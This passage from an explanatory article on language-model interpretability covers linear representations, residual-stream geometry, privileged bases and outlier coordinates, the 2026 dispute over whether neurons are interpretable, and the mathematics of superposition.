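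Zhang and colleagues tracked how a model came to represent an entity the same way across different facts. They took the layer 5 activation for an entity from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer incorrectly, even though it had memorised its training examples. The model began to answer correctly after the swap at about the time it learned to answer new two-hop questions. Sharing one set of weights was therefore not enough to make the representation consistent from the start.

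Larger models can also represent the same concept in two forms. Balesni and colleagues speculated that a bridge entity might need one form when the model is about to output it and another when the model uses it to look up a second fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on changed facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could name the new country, but they often couldn't name its head of state when the question referred to it only as the person's country.

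Shi then examined the activation at the end of the description, "the country of citizenship of" the person, in Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 24 of 28, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. Replacing it with the activation that the original model produces for the new entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", raised accuracy on two-hop questions from below 30% to about 55%. The later layers could already use "Japan", but fine-tuning had not put it into the form they use. An observer who learned to recognize "Japan" from activations where the model is about to say it could likewise miss the form that matters for reasoning.

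Context can also change a probe's reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. To keep the probe from just tracking how the model would reply, they included prompts in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model is supposed to give wrong answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its scores reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", so that factual answers scored as non-factual.

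The model may have reversed because it changed how it represents factuality, or because it kept the same representation and changed its assessment of the answers. Lampinen and colleagues think that the conversation may lead the model to play a role, which fits the second explanation better. In that case the direction is stable but represents something like "true for the character I am playing", and an observer who labels it "true" has found a real concept but misnamed it. Under either explanation, a representation learned in one kind of context needs testing in others before anyone relies on it.

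### Additive, but linear in what?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", and researchers often cite this to justify linear methods. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt replies that one must first ask what the stream is linear in. The stream is a linear combination of earlier blocks' outputs, each with a weight of 1. But one can write a network without residual connections in the same form, by giving the latest layer a weight of 1 and all earlier layers 0, so every neural network is linear in this sense.

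When we add a vector v to the stream, the blocks that follow receive a different input and produce different outputs. As a result, the activation several layers later generally doesn't change by v or by some simple function of v. The stream therefore generally lacks a more useful kind of linearity, which would let us predict the effect of adding v.

The toy neuron from the first section, which reads "spider" and writes "eight", shows why. When the spider component is 2, the neuron adds 2 units of "eight". If we first add three units of "spider", it adds 5, three more than before. If we subtract three units instead, the component becomes −1, the nonlinearity replaces it with zero, and the neuron adds nothing, only two fewer than before. Opposite changes to the stream don't have opposite effects, and a real model passes the difference through many more blocks.

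Hewitt also rejects the idea that blocks read linearly, because a function that begins with a linear map is "no more linear for it". The note's objection to linear writing applies only to models that normalise a block's output, and many transformers normalise only the input. In those models, an MLP block's output is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, although the weights depend nonlinearly on the stream.

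Linear methods may still work. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream can change high-level behaviour in useful ways, and suggests that residual connections may make additive solutions easier to learn. But Hewitt objects to treating the architecture as evidence that a method is valid, and wants methods judged by their results instead. For example, reading a middle layer through the unembedding isn't guaranteed to show what the model will output, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

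### A theorem about linear readers

*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, from February 2026, argues instead that the architecture does explain the success of linear methods. It makes four assumptions about a transformer:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- The unembedding and the part of an attention head that moves information act as linear maps on the stream.
- The same parameters apply at every position.
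- The logits are a linear function of the final stream.

The paper then defines a "communicable" feature. Such a feature f must have the same value in at least two contexts, and a linear reader must be able to recover it. For the unembedding W_U, this means that some fixed list of weights φ satisfies

φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation in that context and g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem is that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace, a set of directions, that is the same in all contexts.

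Let w = W_Uᵀ φ. Then the left side is the dot product w · h(c). If two contexts c₁ and c₂ have the same feature value, then w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component along w therefore gives the value of g(f(c)) in every context.

This doesn't contradict Hewitt, because the definition requires that one weighted sum recover the feature in every context. The theorem shows that linearly readable features have a stable location, but not that the concepts a model uses are linearly readable, as premises 3 and 4 would require. The paper does give a reason to expect linear form near the output. The unembedding has to score far more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so it helps if tokens with related meanings share directions.

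The main experiment in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* tests whether a linear reader produces a linear form. It used a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The paper concludes that linear readers force a linear form, while nonlinear readers only allow one. That may be right for the final layer, but many of the readers in the middle of an ordinary transformer are MLP blocks, so the experiment also supports the main objection to premise 3.

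The paper also predicts that a word supplies the direction for its own concept, so the activation for "France" should help find France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training, this method classified implicit descriptions in Llama 3 8B with 84% accuracy for six kinds of animal and 83% for five countries, but only 52% for six emotions. These figures are for the best single attention head on each task, which makes the method look better, and they are based on the outputs of heads rather than the residual stream. The paper acknowledges that its theory may not cover the queries and keys that control attention.

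Hewitt's position is therefore safer for middle layers. The architecture makes linear representations convenient, but only experiments can show how often models use them.

### What an observer can expect to find

The argument still gives good reason to look inside the residual stream. If a model works out an answer in steps that cross layers, some later block must read the intermediate result. That block is a fairly simple function of the activations, so a fairly simple function can read the result.

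The argument implies that such a function exists, but not how to find it. It doesn't specify which layer, positions or direction to examine, and it provides no labelled examples from which to learn the function's form. It also doesn't imply that the result is a concept people have. Darade and Thorat's models found digits without using the quotient from the textbook method, so an observer expecting the textbook steps would have looked for the wrong thing. The result has to be usable by later layers, but in some cases there may be no word for it.

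## Why a concept is a direction and not one coordinate

An activation from Kimi K3 is a list of 7,168 numbers. In a standard transformer, there is a mathematical reason not to expect each number to stand for its own concept, with one representing spiders and another French. Rotating the residual stream's axes would mix the coordinates together, but if the weights were adjusted to match, the model would still give exactly the same answers.

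### The rotation argument

A rotation is a matrix R that turns every vector about the origin and keeps all lengths and angles the same. In symbols, RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector alone. Take a trained transformer, pick any rotation, and make three changes:

1. Replace each token's embedding x with Rx.
2. Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. This covers the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads, the input weights of the MLP blocks, and the unembedding.
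3. Replace each matrix V that writes to the stream with RV.

The stream now starts at Rh instead of h. The first block reads WRᵀRh = Wh, as before, so everything inside the block stays the same, including the attention weights and the neurons' activations, a. The block then writes RVa instead of Va, and the stream becomes Rh + RVa = R(h + Va), the rotated version of its old value. The same holds for every later block. At the end the unembedding computes W_U RᵀRh = W_U h, so every logit is the same for every prompt, although almost every number in the stream has changed.

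Normalisation complicates this slightly. Many current models use RMS normalisation:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the width of the stream, g holds one learned gain per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A rotation doesn't change rms(h), because that depends only on the vector's length. The effect of the gains does depend on the choice of coordinates, since tripling the second entry and then rotating gives a different vector from rotating and then tripling the second entry.

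However, we can move the gains into the weights. Multiplying by g entry by entry is the same as multiplying by the diagonal matrix G of gains, so a block reads WGh / rms(h). If we replace W with W′ = WG, the normalisation no longer needs gains and the block reads the same values as before. For example, a neuron with input weights (2, 5) behind gains of 3 and 0.1 becomes a neuron with input weights (6, 0.5) and no gains. The argument then works with W′Rᵀ. The classic version of normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can apply it in advance to everything the blocks write, and we can merge the added constant into the reading block's own constants.

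Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a trained language model with 200 million parameters and a single gain shared by all coordinates. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's test loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation. The rotation changed it by much less than retraining from a different random start would.

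The same trick fails inside an MLP block. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by a quarter turn, they become (1, 1). The nonlinearity leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the architecture singles out the neurons as a coordinate system. Researchers call this a privileged basis, and the architecture doesn't give the residual stream one.

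### Two strengths in two numbers

Suppose a model represents two concepts by the directions u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (−0.8, 0.6), and an activation contains two units of the first and one of the second:

h = 2u + 1v = (1.2, 1.6) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

Neither coordinate reveals the strengths 2 and 1. The first would also be 0.4 if the activation contained six units of u and four of v. The dot products do recover the strengths:

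h · u = 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

h · v = 0.4 × (−0.8) + 2.2 × 0.6 = 1

The rotation whose rows are u and v turns h into (2, 1), so in that copy of the model each coordinate happens to hold one concept. A quarter turn gives (−2.2, 0.4) instead. All these copies compute the same function, and the dot product of the rotated h with the rotated u is 2 in every copy, even though the coordinates differ.

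The argument shows only that the function doesn't favour the coordinates. Rotating a model would move a concept stored along a line to another line, and one stored around a circle to another circle, so the claim that concepts are directions at all needs its own evidence.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call that claim the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, defines it as the idea that models represent high-level concepts linearly, as directions in a representation space.

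The idea that a concept is a direction is older than transformers. Zhong (2026), in *Linear representation hypothesis, feature superposition*, traces it to word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it in text. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". This works if the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so a single direction represents gender for both pairs. Zhong also points to earlier related methods such as eigenfaces, which describe a photograph of a face as a weighted sum of standard faces.

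Unlike a word embedding, an activation depends on all the text so far, so finding linear structure in word embeddings didn't guarantee that transformers would have it too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a series of studies that have since found it in language models.

Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis a precise form at the model's output. The probability of token y after prompt x is proportional to

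exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the normalised final activation and γ(y) is the row of the unembedding for y. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, meaning outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". The concept has a direction γ_W if the difference between the two rows is a positive multiple of γ_W for every pair:

γ("queen") − γ("king") = α γ_W

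The multiple α may vary from pair to pair. A method for reading the concept follows directly. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α (λ · γ_W)

The dot product with γ_W is therefore a linear probe that measures how strongly the model favours the female word in such a pair.

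To change the concept, we add a steering vector λ_W to the activation. This should shift the odds towards "queen" without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. The steering vector needn't equal the reading vector. Suppose we read gender by a dot product with (1, 0) and language by a dot product with (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged, so (1, −1) is the steering vector for gender.

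The link between reading vectors and steering vectors depends on the choice of inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The dot product is one such rule, and a · Mb is another if M is a suitable symmetric matrix. Take the M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under this rule, the reading vectors for gender, (1, 0), and language, (1, 1), are perpendicular, since (1, 0) · M(1, 1) = 0. Multiplying by M also turns each reading vector into its steering vector. The gender vector becomes (1, −1), and the language vector becomes (0, 1), which changes language but not gender.

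Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes independent concepts perpendicular in this way. They proved that such an inner product converts reading vectors into steering vectors in general, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes. For M, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding's rows. They also found linear concept directions in LLaMA-2.

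The ordinary dot product may not be the right way to measure angles between concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, at this last step, any invertible linear change to the activations leaves the output probabilities the same if the unembedding changes to match. Such a change can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching alters angles, so the outputs alone can't show whether two concepts are perpendicular. There is less freedom earlier in the network, because stretching the stream would change the length that each normalisation step divides by.

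### One name for several claims

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, the claim that a flat boundary separates true statements from false ones remains true after any invertible linear change of the representation. The claim that the directions for gender and language are at right angles remains true after rotations but generally not after stretching. The claim that the 412th coordinate stands for spiders usually fails after either.

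One result partly supports the more permissive versions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem under which, given certain conditions, either every model with the same output distribution has a given linear property or none does. Such a property would then depend on what the model predicts, so if one lab found it, another lab whose model made identical predictions would find it too.

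The formal version of the linear representation hypothesis covers fewer concepts than people usually apply the hypothesis to. It requires a concept to have two values and a pair of single tokens that differ only in that concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework* notes that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can fit several concepts at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite, though researchers have found a direction for it in a language model. The survey also warns that language models keep changing, unlike the universe physicists study, so a finding about LLaMA-2 may not hold for the models that replace it.

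Park and colleagues' derivation of the reading vector does not cover intermediate layers, because it relies on the unembedding, which acts only on the final activation. The evidence that concepts are directions in those layers comes from experiments, and some of these have found exceptions, such as concepts that models arrange in circles.

### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. If the coordinates of the stream were arbitrary, a strong concept would instead spread over all of them. A random direction in a stream 1,280 numbers wide has a component of about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length along a typical coordinate.

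Elhage and colleagues looked for such outliers in their own 200-million-parameter model, which has a stream of that width. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted the coordinates that ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, roughly 2–5% of the total.

Because a cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a random direction behave like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Fourth powers make kurtosis very sensitive to extreme entries. In a stream of 1,280 otherwise ordinary entries with a variance of 1, setting one entry to 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation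 to the same activations. The original coordinates were therefore special in some way, even though the rotated model would have worked just as well.

To find the cause, they removed the suspects one at a time. Normalisation with separate gains treats coordinates differently, so they trained a model with one shared gain. It performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding error, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and a model might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model had hardly affected its loss, which counts against that idea. Elhage and colleagues then trained two more models with rotations built in:

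- In one, every block worked in a shared coordinate system, and a fixed random rotation separated that system from the stream.
- In the other, every read and every write had its own random rotation.

Both models learned as well as the ordinary model, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared coordinate system, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates where the blocks computed. In the model with independent rotations, only small traces of them remained, mainly in early layers. The special coordinates thus seem to arise only when many blocks work in the same coordinate system, and the model gains nothing measurable from them.

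That left the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, as a possible cause. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to 3 and 4, while Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes the same comparison for a whole network and attributes the effect to Adam in its title. Elhage and colleagues had been more cautious. They considered Adam the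 most likely remaining cause but allowed for a mechanism nobody had identified.

Setting the outlier coordinates to zero makes a model's predictions much worse, according to Conjecture's *basic facts about language model internals*. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) offers an explanation: in a set of modern models, these coordinates generally act as a specialised module that raises or blocks the prediction of frequent tokens through the unembedding. That is a readable function for a few coordinates, and more ordinary concepts may line up with the axes too, as the single-coordinate search in *The Signs Were Always There* suggests.

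This doesn't harm methods that read directions, because a coordinate axis is itself a direction and a linear probe can find it as easily as any other. It does affect methods that compare whole activations. In the example with one entry at 20, that entry accounts for almost a quarter of the vector's squared length, so two activations that share it look alike even if their other entries are unrelated.

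### The 2026 dispute about neurons

Neurons have a privileged basis by design, and researchers once hoped to read networks one neuron at a time. Many gave up because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts overlap in the same neurons. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large learned list.

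In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. The argument became much more prominent in October, when Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that most of what had looked like arbitrary packing was "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things as well. For example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" too, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

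Cammarata co-wrote the work that made the car-and-cat neuron famous, and has since reinterpreted it. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's new analysis covers what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. V-shaped outlines excite it, including pointed fox faces and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it. The old method generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and whiskers and fur appeared in them because the training set contained so many cats and dogs.

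Cammarata tested superposition itself by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks start packing unrelated features together when they run out of room, these ten neurons should have been uninterpretable mixtures. Instead, all ten were interpretable, only broader. One detected curves and rings, which had previously taken ten detectors for different angles. The result is striking, but curves at different angles are already alike, so a layer that handles unrelated subjects would be a harder test.

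The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes.

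Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally.

Goodfire followed on November 10 with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports three tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

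They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using this description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

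The paper largely answers Potts. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. The 73% is better evidence, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token. testingthewaters (2026) raised a different problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Safety researchers want explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal. testingthewaters therefore asked for results on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

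The sparsity figure also came from one model. A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons a model must keep for each token if loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. In Goodfire's own model, one expert in each layer is always active, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not the 7.8% their headline figure implies.

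These results help reconcile Hilton with Goodfire. Each neuron may have a short, accurate description, but explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model handles a single token would still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### What a neuron writes

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's role by its input and output connections. Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on its output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They interpreted it with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector in the residual stream into the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes "John" more likely in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, although its inputs appear unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron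 fires had missed the link to "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a concept's form may carry over from one layer to the next. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons were related to the fact.

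Suppose these findings hold up and every neuron in a model has a clear meaning. The coordinates of the residual stream would be no easier to read, because a neuron doesn't write to a coordinate of its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what it does: it adds its activation, a single number, times one fixed vector. The MLP blocks' total contribution to the stream is therefore

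a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector. Take two perfectly readable neurons whose output vectors are u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (−0.8, 0.6). If their activations are 2 and 1, together they write (0.4, 2.2), and each coordinate is a mixture of both. Rotating the model replaces each wᵢ with Rwᵢ and leaves every aᵢ alone. A correct description of a neuron is thus correct in every rotated copy of the model, while a description of a coordinate generally isn't.

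The neurons do provide directions that may already have a meaning, without the need for labelled examples. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that adding neurons' output vectors to the stream steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons' activations also detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

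Reading the same directions back out of the stream is harder than writing them in, because the stream holds only the sum of what the neurons, the embedding and the attention heads wrote. Dot products could separate the contributions of u and v exactly, because the two vectors were perpendicular. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, but its stream is 5,376 numbers wide and so has room for at most 5,376 perpendicular directions. Most of its neurons' output vectors must overlap with others, so a dot product with one of them also picks up part of what other neurons wrote. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and partly because overlap in both places would create too much noise.

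## More concepts than dimensions

A residual stream 4,096 numbers wide can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that can discuss John Coltrane, hash browns and plate tectonics needs far more concepts than that, so if each concept has its own direction, many directions must overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, can work because any one piece of text involves only a few of the model's concepts. The overlap causes interference, which means the reading for one concept includes part of the strength of others.

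Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They chose the concepts in the training data and used networks small enough to examine completely.

### Five concepts in two numbers

Each input is a list x of n concept strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

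h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for concept i, so Wᵀh contains the dot product of h with each direction. b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight on more important concepts.

How a network stores five concepts in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. If every concept is always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't store the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stores four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

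Suppose a network must store two equally important concepts in one number, h. It can give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both concepts are active. If only the first is active, at 0.7, the network correctly recovers 0.7 and 0. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h is 0.2, and the network wrongly recovers 0.2 and 0.

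Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a concept is active. Storing two concepts in opposite directions, with no constants, gives an average squared error of p²/3. Storing the first concept perfectly and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions are better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, they reduce the error from 0.031 to 0.003, but at p = 1 they raise it from 0.08 to 0.33.

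Without the ReLU nonlinearity, the reading for the absent concept would stay at −0.7, so a single active concept would cause an error. A purely linear network never benefits from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 concepts that were equally important and equally sparse. To measure what share of a dimension each concept received, they used

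D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum includes concept i itself, so a concept with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an opposite pair, each concept scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each direction has a cosine of −1/2 with the other two, and the score is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

As sparsity changed, the scores clustered at a few such fractions. Besides pairs and triangles, the networks formed tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8), which look like a cube with its top face twisted by an eighth of a turn. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. The solutions are similar because, when one concept is active, ReLU removes any negative reading it produces for the others, so training mainly pushes directions apart.

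The regular shapes depend on how often concepts occur and whether they occur together. When one of five concepts in a pentagon was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the rarer concept was no longer represented. Concepts that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while concepts that never did tended to get opposite ones. When two concepts always occurred together and there were too few dimensions, the network sometimes stored only a direction for their combination, where a person might expect to find two.

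Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata and others have since challenged superposition as an account of neurons. The residual stream is different because many more components write to it than it has dimensions, and we can estimate how much interference to expect.

### How much interference to expect

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so two random directions are almost perpendicular.

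If k concepts are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent concept should be 0, but each active concept adds its small overlap with the absent one. These overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical error is √k/64 rather than k/64. For 100 active concepts, it is 10/64, or about 0.16.

| Active concepts | Typical error, 4,096 dimensions | Typical error, 7,168 dimensions (Kimi K3) | Absent concepts that read above 0.5, per million (4,096 dimensions) |
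|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.12 | about 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.37 | about 156,000 |

The last column assumes the errors follow a bell curve. With 100 concepts active and a cut-off of 0.5, testing for a single absent concept gives a false alarm less than once in a thousand tries. Scanning for a million concepts gives about 700 false alarms, along with the 100 concepts that are really there. Interference is therefore a much bigger problem for an observer who doesn't know what to look for.

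Trained directions aren't random, and their overlaps can help with reading concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together. If their directions are similar, each strengthens the reading for the other. The same overlap is misleading when a text describes Christmas in July.

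Interference also makes it harder to trace how a model computes. A neuron that reads "spider" responds slightly to every concept whose direction overlaps with that of "spider", so its weights appear to connect it to unrelated concepts. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these false connections a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one prompt.

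### Storing is cheaper than reading

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of concepts a stream can hold depends on which of two claims must hold. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, h = Az, where z lists the strengths of m concepts. Linear accessibility means that each concept has a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives the concept's strength, with an error below ε. Researchers have often treated these claims as equivalent.

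Suppose at most k concepts are active at once, and let d be the number of dimensions. (Garg and colleagues call these "neurons", but in the residual stream they are coordinates.) If any decoder is allowed, a classical result from a field called compressed sensing gives a number of dimensions that is enough:

d = O(k log(m/k))

For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues proved that one number is enough and that a slightly smaller one is necessary:

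enough: d = O(k² log m)

necessary: d = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k))

O and Ω hide constant factors, which in the linear case depend on ε. The number of concepts m appears only inside a logarithm in all three formulas, so a stream can hold exponentially more concepts than it has dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of concepts active at once, for a general decoder and to k² for a linear one.

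The general decoder uses the whole activation at once. It picks the list of strengths with the smallest total among all the lists that would produce h. If "spider" alone accounts for the activation, this list leaves out every concept that merely overlaps with "spider". A linear probe can't make that correction because its weights are the same for every activation.

The square arises because the probe must work for every combination of k concepts. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up. To keep their total below ε, each overlap must be smaller than ε/k. Since random directions overlap by about 1/√d, this takes about k²/ε² dimensions. The factor log m arises because the largest chance overlap grows as we add directions.

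That argument shows how many dimensions are enough. To show that no cleverer arrangement could do much better, Garg and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Make a table that lists how strongly each concept's probe responds to every concept. Because the table is built from vectors with d entries, its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d.
2. A table with ones on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
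3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that with so many interfering pairs, some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other concepts.
4. At least k of those push the reading in the same direction. When they are active together, the error exceeds ε.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help much. If an activation without the concept gives a higher dot product than one with it, no increasing function can put the two in the right order.

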